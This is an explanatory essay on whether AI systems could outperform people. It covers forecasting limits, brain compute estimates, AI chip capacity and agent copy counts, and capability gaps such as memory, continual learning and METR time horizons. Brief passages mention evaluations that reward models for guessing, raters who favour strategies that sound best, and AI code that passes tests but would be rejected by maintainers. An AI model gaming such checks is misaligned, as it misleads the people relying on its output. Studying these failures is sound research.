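Real systems complicate the formula because large errors may grow at a different rate from tiny ones. In strongly turbulent fluids, according to *Predictability in the large*, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so an error ten times larger grows at a hundredth of the rate. If this held at every scale, an error would take a time proportional to *Δ*² − *δ*² to grow from *δ* to *Δ*. If the initial error were a tenth of *Δ*, perfect measurements would then extend the forecast by only about 1%.

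But the same result also means that forecasters can still predict the broad features of a system long after they lose track of the small ones, because large errors grow slowly. For example, they can predict where a storm will be tomorrow without knowing where each gust will blow.

### Which social questions are like the weather

Barak and Edelman acknowledge that they use "chaotic" loosely when they apply it to companies and countries. There is no agreed value of *λ* for an election, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many months ahead a forecaster can predict. It does show that such a limit can exist even for a forecaster with enormous computing power.

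Some social outcomes are much easier to predict than others. *FuturICT* (2011), a proposal for modelling society on a large scale, restricts long-term forecasts to a few global trends, such as population growth, and says that exact timing is generally hard to predict. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) says that the detailed ups and downs of stock markets are hard to predict, but that the consequences of changing interest rates are partly foreseeable. An economist may therefore know roughly how higher rates will affect borrowing without being able to predict daily share prices.

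Social forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can also change the outcome they predict, because people react to them. If a respected forecaster predicts a petrol shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one. If she predicts an easy victory for a candidate, supporters may stay at home and make the forecast wrong. *FuturICT* suggests that researchers with enough data could work out which effect to expect, but a competitor who sees the forecast can still choose to defy it.

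In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the failures of bad models from real unpredictability. They predicted how widely Twitter users would share a post, using only what was known before it went out. They divided success into skill, meaning the lasting qualities of the post and its author, and luck, meaning everything random. If *F* is the share of the variation in success that remains among posts with equal skill, the best possible model can explain a share 1 − *F* of the variation. This limit ranges from zero, when success is all luck, to 100%, when it is all skill.

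Martin and colleagues' best model explained less than half of the variation in how widely posts spread, even though it had an unusual amount of information, including how identical content had done before. A better model might exist, so this result alone doesn't prove that luck caused the rest. They therefore also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network where they knew everything in advance. They could predict much more accurately there, but even small errors in judging a post's quality substantially lowered the limit on prediction. They concluded that the practical limit was probably close to what their model had achieved. That limit depends on what the forecaster can find out, so a system that gathers better information could still raise it.

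Martin and colleagues also note that forecasts improve greatly when the forecaster can see early results. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good guide to its total earnings. They exclude this "peeking" because it doesn't explain how to make a successful film, but it matters a great deal in a contest. A retailer that can't predict next year's fashions can still check sales in the morning and change its orders by noon. Digital systems are fast and can watch thousands of products at once, so an unpredictable market may give them an advantage over slower rivals. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest against plans that nobody can revise along the way.

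### Has anyone found the ceiling?

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept that ceilings exist but ask how anyone knows where they are. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to put the ceiling at the human level, since people vary greatly and the best performers keep being surpassed. In 1980, someone looking for the limit of forecasting would probably have pointed to professional pundits. Philip Tetlock's research then identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, and later teams of them with better tools did better still. Evolution never selected humans for accurate geopolitical forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if humans had reached the best possible score.

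The AI Futures Project also rejects the claim that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare. Size is hard to define too, since a long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, but everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than both. Self-driving cars have progressed slowly, yet some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The delay may therefore be due more to how much experience machines needed at the time, which could change, than to a limit on how fast anyone can learn in the real world.

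Chess is the critics' favourite example of a wrongly predicted limit on computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) recounts how the chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch the following year. For many years afterwards, Kasparov argued that a person working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing.

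Narayanan and Kapoor already treat chess as an exception because speed matters so much in it, so *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds examples that don't depend on quick reactions. Human methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI systems have found new proofs for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years. These cases show that experts can be stuck far below the best possible performance without knowing it. They are weaker evidence about elections, which, unlike protein shapes, depend on what millions of people have yet to decide.

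Critics also dispute the essay's separation of intelligence from power. The most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that they hire people who are. Intelligence would then be necessary for power but not sufficient. A capable system could also hire people and use other AI systems, so humans wouldn't be the only ones with tools and helpers.

Daniel Reeves, who worked on prediction markets, accepts that forecasting has a ceiling but expects AI eventually to surpass people by a wide margin at most other things. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he describes a study in which he and his co-authors compared ways of predicting American football games, baseball games and film revenues. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, did only slightly better than polls or very simple statistical models.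 He thinks most things people forecast are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, and he expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting them in the next couple of years.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander questions how far those results apply. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because predictable games would lose viewers. World politics has no such rules. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improved on simple guessing by about three times as much as the markets did in Reeves's sports data. A limit measured in football is therefore weak evidence about the limit on predicting wars and elections.

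Alexander also uses chess to estimate how far below perfection an expert can be. When computers first beat the world champion, an extra pawn restored the human's lead. Computers can now give up about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far from perfect. He compares forecasting with this gap and with two earlier improvements in prediction to make three rough guesses about how well the best possible AI could forecast. By these guesses, if human experts gave an event a 50% chance and it happened, the AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%.

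These figures rest on loose analogies, as Alexander admits, but they narrow the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say people are near the ceiling, and a gap of four percentage points might count as near. Whether it also counts as "meaningfully" outperforming people depends partly on how often someone can use the advantage.

### Small advantages repeated many times

An advantage that is hard to notice in one decision can determine who ends up with the money when it is repeated many times. Suppose a trader makes independent, even-money bets of equal size and has a 54% chance of winning each one. After ten bets, she has less than a 50% chance of being ahead. After a thousand, she has a more than 99% chance, and her expected profit is 80 times the stake on a single bet. If she instead increases her stakes as her money grows, the gains compound.

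Digital systems are well suited to this because they can look for small advantages in many places at once. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports one forecasting company founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A skilled person might need several hours to find one mispriced bet and could put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price moved, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week.

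The founder didn't expect to repeat the gain, which would have required $200 billion. His AI had already taken most of the easy money, and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Politics offers fewer chances to use a small advantage repeatedly. A party that fights hundreds of seats and tests thousands of advertisements can benefit from a small improvement in each, but a government deciding whether to go to war can't repeat the decision many times and rely on the average result.

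## How much computing power would be needed

A system's advantages are of no use unless someone has the hardware to run it. The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. Nobody knows how many FLOP/s a system would need to outperform most people in politics, business, science and finance. But human brains already do this work, so researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power would match a brain.

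### Estimating the brain

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The first method counts the electrical pulses, called spikes, that neurons send to one another across junctions called synapses. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations to reproduce each spike's effect, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

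Carlsmith finds this range plausible. Much of the disagreement is about what the count leaves out. Neurons also release chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, and other brain cells, called glia, may contribute to the brain's computation. Some neuroscientists want evidence before adding detail to a simple model, while others want evidence before leaving out any of the biology. Carlsmith thinks the arguments for lower numbers are stronger, though he admits that the experts he consulted may already have favored lower numbers.

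The second method takes the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in the 1990s with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He estimated that it detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Computer vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Estimates based on some recent neural-network models of retinal cells are also higher than Moravec's.

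Physics limits how many operations the brain can perform. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations it can perform each second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but several experts were confident in arguments of this kind. He only briefly discusses a fourth method, based on how much information travels between parts of the brain.

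Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required.

These numbers are estimates of how much computing power would probably be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers uses a whole brain for minutes, while a computer needs only a few operations. An efficient system might likewise do a job in finance or science with much less computing than a brain uses.

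The condition about software is hard to meet. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Any laptop can simulate 302 simple model neurons, but nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also points out that in 2020 an Nvidia V100 chip delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for around $10,000. Ten of them would have reached his central estimate for about $100,000, but no one knew how to program them to do what a person does.

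### Running one copy and training a model

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. A model reads and writes text in word fragments called tokens, and many models use only some of their parameters, or weights, for each token. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time. Each parameter in use, called an active parameter, takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with *N* active parameters needs about 2*N* operations per token, plus some extra to relate the token to the text before it.

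A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. On a chip that delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, this gives

(3 × 10¹⁴) / (2 × 10¹¹) = 1,500 tokens a second.

In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second, or roughly 26 words, as the slowest speed users find acceptable. One copy of this model running at that speed needs 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a brain. Either much of human thinking can be reproduced with less arithmetic than the brain appears to use, or present models still leave out much of what brains do, or both.

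Training takes about 6*N* operations per token, because the computer must also calculate how to change each weight. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. One chip would need almost 1,300 years. A hundred thousand chips could do it in under five days if they all kept the same pace, which is why the companies that train leading models build such large data centres.

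The largest training run in one of Epoch AI's lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Thirty-one years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 31. Training Grok 4 therefore took about 500 times as much computing, or five times as much if the brain runs at the top of Carlsmith's range. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution had already built into the brain, but it still gives little reason to think that today's training runs are too small.

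### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

A chip can reach 1,500 tokens a second only if it always has numbers ready to work on. In a single conversation it doesn't, because it must fetch the active weights from memory again for every token. At one byte each, 100 billion weights take up 100 gigabytes. Nvidia's GB200 chips can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so one chip could fetch the weights about 80 times a second and produce at most about 80 tokens a second, with most of its arithmetic units idle.

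Developers get round this by processing many conversations together, so that the chip fetches the weights once for all of them. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Total output rose until about 870 people were using the rack at once. Beyond that, the limit was how fast the chips could do arithmetic, and adding users only slowed the service for everyone.

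Long inputs make this much harder. The system has to reread its numerical record of the conversation for every new token, and relating each token to a longer text also takes more arithmetic. The problem is worst for agents, because they accumulate files, error messages and the results of earlier commands. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) tests hardware on coding sessions in which the average request has about 27,000 input tokens and the longest about 131,000. Reusing the stored record saves a lot of computation, but the record still takes up memory.

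### The world's AI chips

Epoch AI counts chips in "H100-equivalents", comparing each chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic with that of the H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at over 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, published in September 2026, estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

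According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published the same month, reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Newer chips have better memory and faster links to one another, neither of which is measured in FLOP/s.

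The largest data centre by power in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 in Memphis. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About 80% of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

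### How many copies could run at once

Epoch AI's May 2026 model can be used to make a first estimate of the number of copies. It covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and is based on the assumption that they all run Kimi K2.6. The estimate is the model's totals divided by 35 tokens a second.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
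| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 14 million |

These figures need several adjustments. A model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three times as much arithmetic as Kimi K2.6. But the modelled chips provide only 40% of the world's computing power, and counting the rest would multiply the total by 2.5. These two changes roughly cancel, so the estimate can leave both out. Developers also need chips for research and training. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between that work and serving users, so halving the number of copies is reasonable. Epoch AI projected that capacity would then grow 3.4 times a year. This gives between 25 million and a billion copies at the end of 2026. At the middle input length, which is close to the average for coding agents, the number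 is about 290 million.

This estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten at best, but it is consistent with a projection based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits chip production. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of October 2026, or billions using cheaper ones. Even at the lower figures, agents could work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States.

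However, a machine can serve fewer agents when each one has to run faster. Artificial Analysis found this when it tested machines at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second per agent. A developer who wants a very large number of very fast agents therefore needs more chips.

A single competitor would need a tiny share of this hardware. By Epoch AI's figures, one 72-chip rack can run about 12,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 with short inputs, or about 300 with the longest. A thousand copies could staff a good-sized company and pool what they learn, and they would fit on four racks even with the longest inputs.

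### Energy and cost

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts would power about 52 million brains. A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so each copy of Kimi K2.6 uses about 10 watts with short inputs and about 400 with the longest, before cooling. Whether the model is more or less efficient than a brain depends on how much of a person's work a copy can do in an hour.

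Even 400 watts of power costs only about 4 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. At that price, a year's electricity for the New Carlisle data centre would cost about $1 billion, compared with a capital cost that Epoch AI puts at $35 billion. Getting that much power to one site is harder than paying for it. A data centre of this size takes about two years to build.

Users pay more than the cost of the electricity. Epoch AI cites reports from spring 2026 that Apple allowed some software engineers up to $300 of AI use a day. With a typical amount of input included, $300 bought about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. A copy writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 an hour, so it would cost about $7.60 an hour with Opus, close to the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and about $1.50 with Kimi.

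The computing cost of a fixed task is falling quickly. If trends in chips and algorithms continue, Genewein and colleagues expect it to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion would cost about $250,000 six years later. They add that competition can be an exception. In computer security, cheaper AI gives attackers and defenders reason to use much more of it, and the winner may still need the most expensive model. Rival traders or political campaigns would face the same pressure.

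Demand could also keep prices up. Epoch AI estimated in May that use was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than capacity, and expected the largest models to become more expensive as a result. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours.

### Whether hardware is still the limit

Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI", meaning that progress would follow the hardware. By 2020, this was probably no longer true for running a system. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes. Twenty V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, costing around $200,000 in total, could have held the weights and run the model, though slowly. Laboratories had such hardware in 2020 but not the weights for a model like this.

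It is less clear how much hardware contributed to those weights. Epoch AI attributes AI progress mainly to scale, and estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Over the same period, researchers have also learned to get the same performance from less computing. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of threefold and sixfold improvement a year. Compounded over six years, these come to factors of about 700 and 47,000. The first is well below the growth in computing and the second is well above it, so the evidence doesn't show which contributed more.

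Advances in hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other research, and a smaller share for final training runs. A shortage of hardware would therefore also slow improvements in software.

Added computing may also improve ability less over time. Genewein and colleagues consider two possibilities. If each equal step in ability requires several times as much computing as the last, even exponential growth in hardware produces only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to computing, progress is exponential too. They think the actual relationship could be anywhere between these two.

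Hardware still limits the companies trying to train the next model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a company that already has a capable model can run a thousand copies of it on a few racks. If those copies can't learn a new job from experience, a million copies with the same weights can't either, and extra chips will help only if someone uses them to train or invent something better.

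## Whether present methods lack abilities that superiority needs

Several prominent AI researchers think today's models lack something that more chips or copies can't supply, but they disagree about what it is.

### Four versions of the objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), thinks present systems lack experience. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Supporters of large language models often cite the essay, but Sutton wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model begins as a store of what people have written. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver argued that human data can't take systems far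 beyond what people already know, so agents should learn throughout their lives from the results of their actions. A model trained to predict text learns what a negotiator would probably say next, but it doesn't find out whether saying it works.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks machines need a world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes how a system could use one to plan. The system reduces what it observes to an abstract summary, predicts the summary that would follow each possible action, and picks the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to its goal. The summaries can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of leaves in the wind.

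LeCun has called language models "an off-ramp" on the road to human-level AI, partly because text contains so little information about the world. He calculates that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through her eyes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large model in 2024. But he has underestimated what models can learn from text. In 2022 he predicted that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. He still thinks language models are not the route to human-level AI, and has left Meta to start a company that builds world models.

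In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A model trained on a million exam questions may be very skilled without being intelligent in this sense. Chollet has revised his position more than the others. When OpenAI's o3 did well on his puzzle test in December 2024, he credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", and in 2025 he cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to five. Models have since done very well on harder versions of the test.

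The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is mainly concerned with reliability. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that neural networks learn statistical patterns that can fail when circumstances differ from the training data, and that developers should combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out months before ChatGPT and looks wrong as a forecast. However, developers added some of what he asked for, since models now write and run programs and use proof checkers. Marcus regards this as support for his view, and he has a point, although the models learned to use these tools through the kind of training he considered inadequate.

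These objections are strongest when combined. A present-day model learns nearly everything before its release, from text and from tasks that someone can grade. Work in the four fields often requires learning after release, from only a few events and without anyone to grade the results. Developers respond by finding substitutes for the missing abilities, so the force of the objections depends largely on how well those substitutes work.

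### A profile of the gaps

*A Definition of AGI*, the October 2025 paper that measures AI against a well-educated adult, tries to identify which abilities AI systems lack. It uses a theory from human intelligence testing to divide general intelligence into ten abilities worth ten points each. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, cite its totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 as a sign of rapid progress, but the scores for each ability are more informative.

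| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

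The scale gives hearing the same weight as reasoning, although an investor needs hearing much less, so the total score is a poor guide to performance in the four fields. The scale also has little room to record recent progress. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, but later models have proved theorems that were far beyond it. The most important result for the argument that present methods lack necessary abilities is that both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

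### Learning on the job

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after a system is deployed. In her first week, a new employee may take up more of her colleagues' time than she saves, but six months later she may be hard to replace. Traders have to find new methods once rivals copy the old ones, and managers learn which suppliers deliver late. Scientists learn when to distrust their instruments, and politicians learn which colleagues keep their promises. Little of this knowledge appears in training text.

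Continuing to train the model, the obvious remedy, can erase older skills. A network stores many skills in the same weights, and a training step that reduces the error on new material does nothing to protect the older skills that depend on them. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve one, such as 1 + 4, and then the sums that involve two. It learned the new sums and quickly lost the old ones. Developers can prevent much of this "catastrophic forgetting" by mixing old material with the new, but then teaching even a small amount of new material requires a lot of training.

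Networks can also become worse at learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear network achieves. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units, so the problem looks solvable, at least in small networks.

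There is also a commercial obstacle. A model that learned from one bank's trades might reveal them to another bank, so each customer would need separate weights. Developers would then lose the savings from serving many customers with the same weights. Adding a small set of extra weights for each customer would cost less, but that set could hold less of what the model learns.

For these reasons, developers mostly leave a released model's weights alone. They let agents keep notes, and every few months they release a new model, perhaps trained partly on what earlier models did. Notes work well for facts, such as a supplier's delivery record, but less well for skills, just as reading a diary of someone's piano lessons doesn't teach you to play.

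### Remembering what happened

A system also needs long-term memory, a lasting store of particular events and facts, even if its skills never change. A negotiator has to remember what the other side conceded in March, and a fund manager has to remember why she bought a share.

The simplest substitute is a long context, where the scaffold puts everything relevant into the text the model reads before it answers. *A Definition of AGI* calls this a "capability contortion", in which a strength compensates for a weakness. A long context works well for a few hundred pages, but a year of correspondence would take up a lot of expensive chip memory.

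Another substitute is retrieval. A program turns each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and gives the model the passages whose numbers are most similar. Suppose an old note records that a supplier always threatens to walk away near the end of a quarter. An email in late June about steel prices may not resemble that note closely enough for the search to find it, and then nothing in the model's input would show that the note exists. The date would probably remind an experienced buyer of the supplier's habit.

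These failures are matters of degree. People also forget most of what they read, while a stored note stays exact and a thousand copies of a model can use it at once. For work that depends on a large written record, such as checking a company's past accounts, a model with good search may already have a better memory than a person.

### Planning over weeks

Running a campaign or a research project takes weeks of work in which earlier decisions limit later ones. Agents manage this by writing a plan to a file, dividing the work among copies of themselves and returning to the plan after each step.

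The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it first pays people with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeed. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success at each length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.

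The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks by November 2026. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in January 2027, a month's work around September 2027, and a working year in late 2028.

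The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their values. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty in human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in March 2026 a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

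The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more steadily with human time for longer tasks, so this is a bigger problem for comparisons with early models than for the recent trend.

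### What a 50% chance is worth

Few employers would trust a worker who fails half the time. METR's curve has the form

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, *h* was about 12 hours, but the length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was only about 70 minutes. These two values give a *β* of about 0.6. If the same curve held at much higher reliability, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the figure of 20 seconds is only an illustration.

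Repeated attempts help less than a model's average success rate suggests, because it often fails the same tasks every time. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, where it succeeds about half the time, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited attempts would then solve only about two-thirds of the tasks, whereas five attempts would solve 97% if each had an independent 50% chance. Someone would also have to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a business plan.

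METR says its human times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it chooses tasks with clear goals. METR's *Notes* record that in March 2026, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-based figures were converted from another index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 33.

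So the evidence points to rapid progress on long, well-defined tasks. It doesn't yet show that an agent can carry out a month-long project whose goal changes halfway through, as goals in politics and business often do.

### Learning from a few examples

A leading model trains on trillions of words, while a 13-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million. The child looks less efficient if her visual data is counted too, as LeCun does, but most of what she sees repeats what she saw a moment earlier. She also learns a new word or the rules of a card game from a few examples.

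Politics, economics, science and finance often provide only a few examples to learn from. A country may have had three banking crises in a century, and a party leader may fight only two or three national elections. Some experiments cost so much that scientists can run them only once.

Models can learn from a few examples without any change to their weights. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task after reading several examples in its prompt. Recent models also propose a rule, test it against the examples, and try another if it fails. This extra computation makes up for the shortage of examples, which helps explain why Chollet changed his mind.

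The method works less well when several rules fit all the examples. A dozen theories might explain the same three banking crises, and more computing can't show which is right without other evidence. Economists have the same difficulty, so a shortage of crises isn't a reason to expect people to do better than digital intelligences. People have the advantage when the missing evidence comes from having lived among other people, as when a politician can tell from a colleague's silence that a deal has failed.

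### Noticing one's own errors

LeCun argues that long answers must go wrong, using the same arithmetic that Barak and Edelman apply to long plans. If each new piece of text has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, almost no 1,000-piece answer will be correct.

This assumes that a model never recovers from an error. Models that write out intermediate steps often go back and correct themselves, and noticing errors can matter more than avoiding them. If a model catches 95% of its errors in time, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.05% per step, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly rises to about 61%.

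Developers also give models outside help, such as program tests or another model that checks the work, but a checker based on the same model tends to miss the same mistakes. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that some common tests of models add to the problem by encouraging guesses. If a correct answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) when it answers. That is positive only when *p* is above 75%, so below that the model does better to say it doesn't know.

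Knowing one's limits matters a great deal in finance, where a trader who thinks she is right 90% of the time but is right only 60% of the time will bet far too much. It also matters in politics, because a politician can't easily take back a false accusation. It matters less in mathematics, where a proof checker can catch a mistake before anyone else sees it. People are often overconfident too, so a machine doesn't have to know its limits perfectly to compare well with them.

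### Judgement without an answer key

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, and the developer can adjust its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in those two subjects, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

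Many important decisions belong to the harder group, including those about what Barak and Edelman call long-term goals. For example, a scientist has to choose which question to work on for the next five years, and a government has to decide whether a compromise is worth the concessions it requires.

Developers can have people rate a model's answers, or have another model rate them against written criteria. But raters score a strategy before its results are known, so they reward the one that sounds best.

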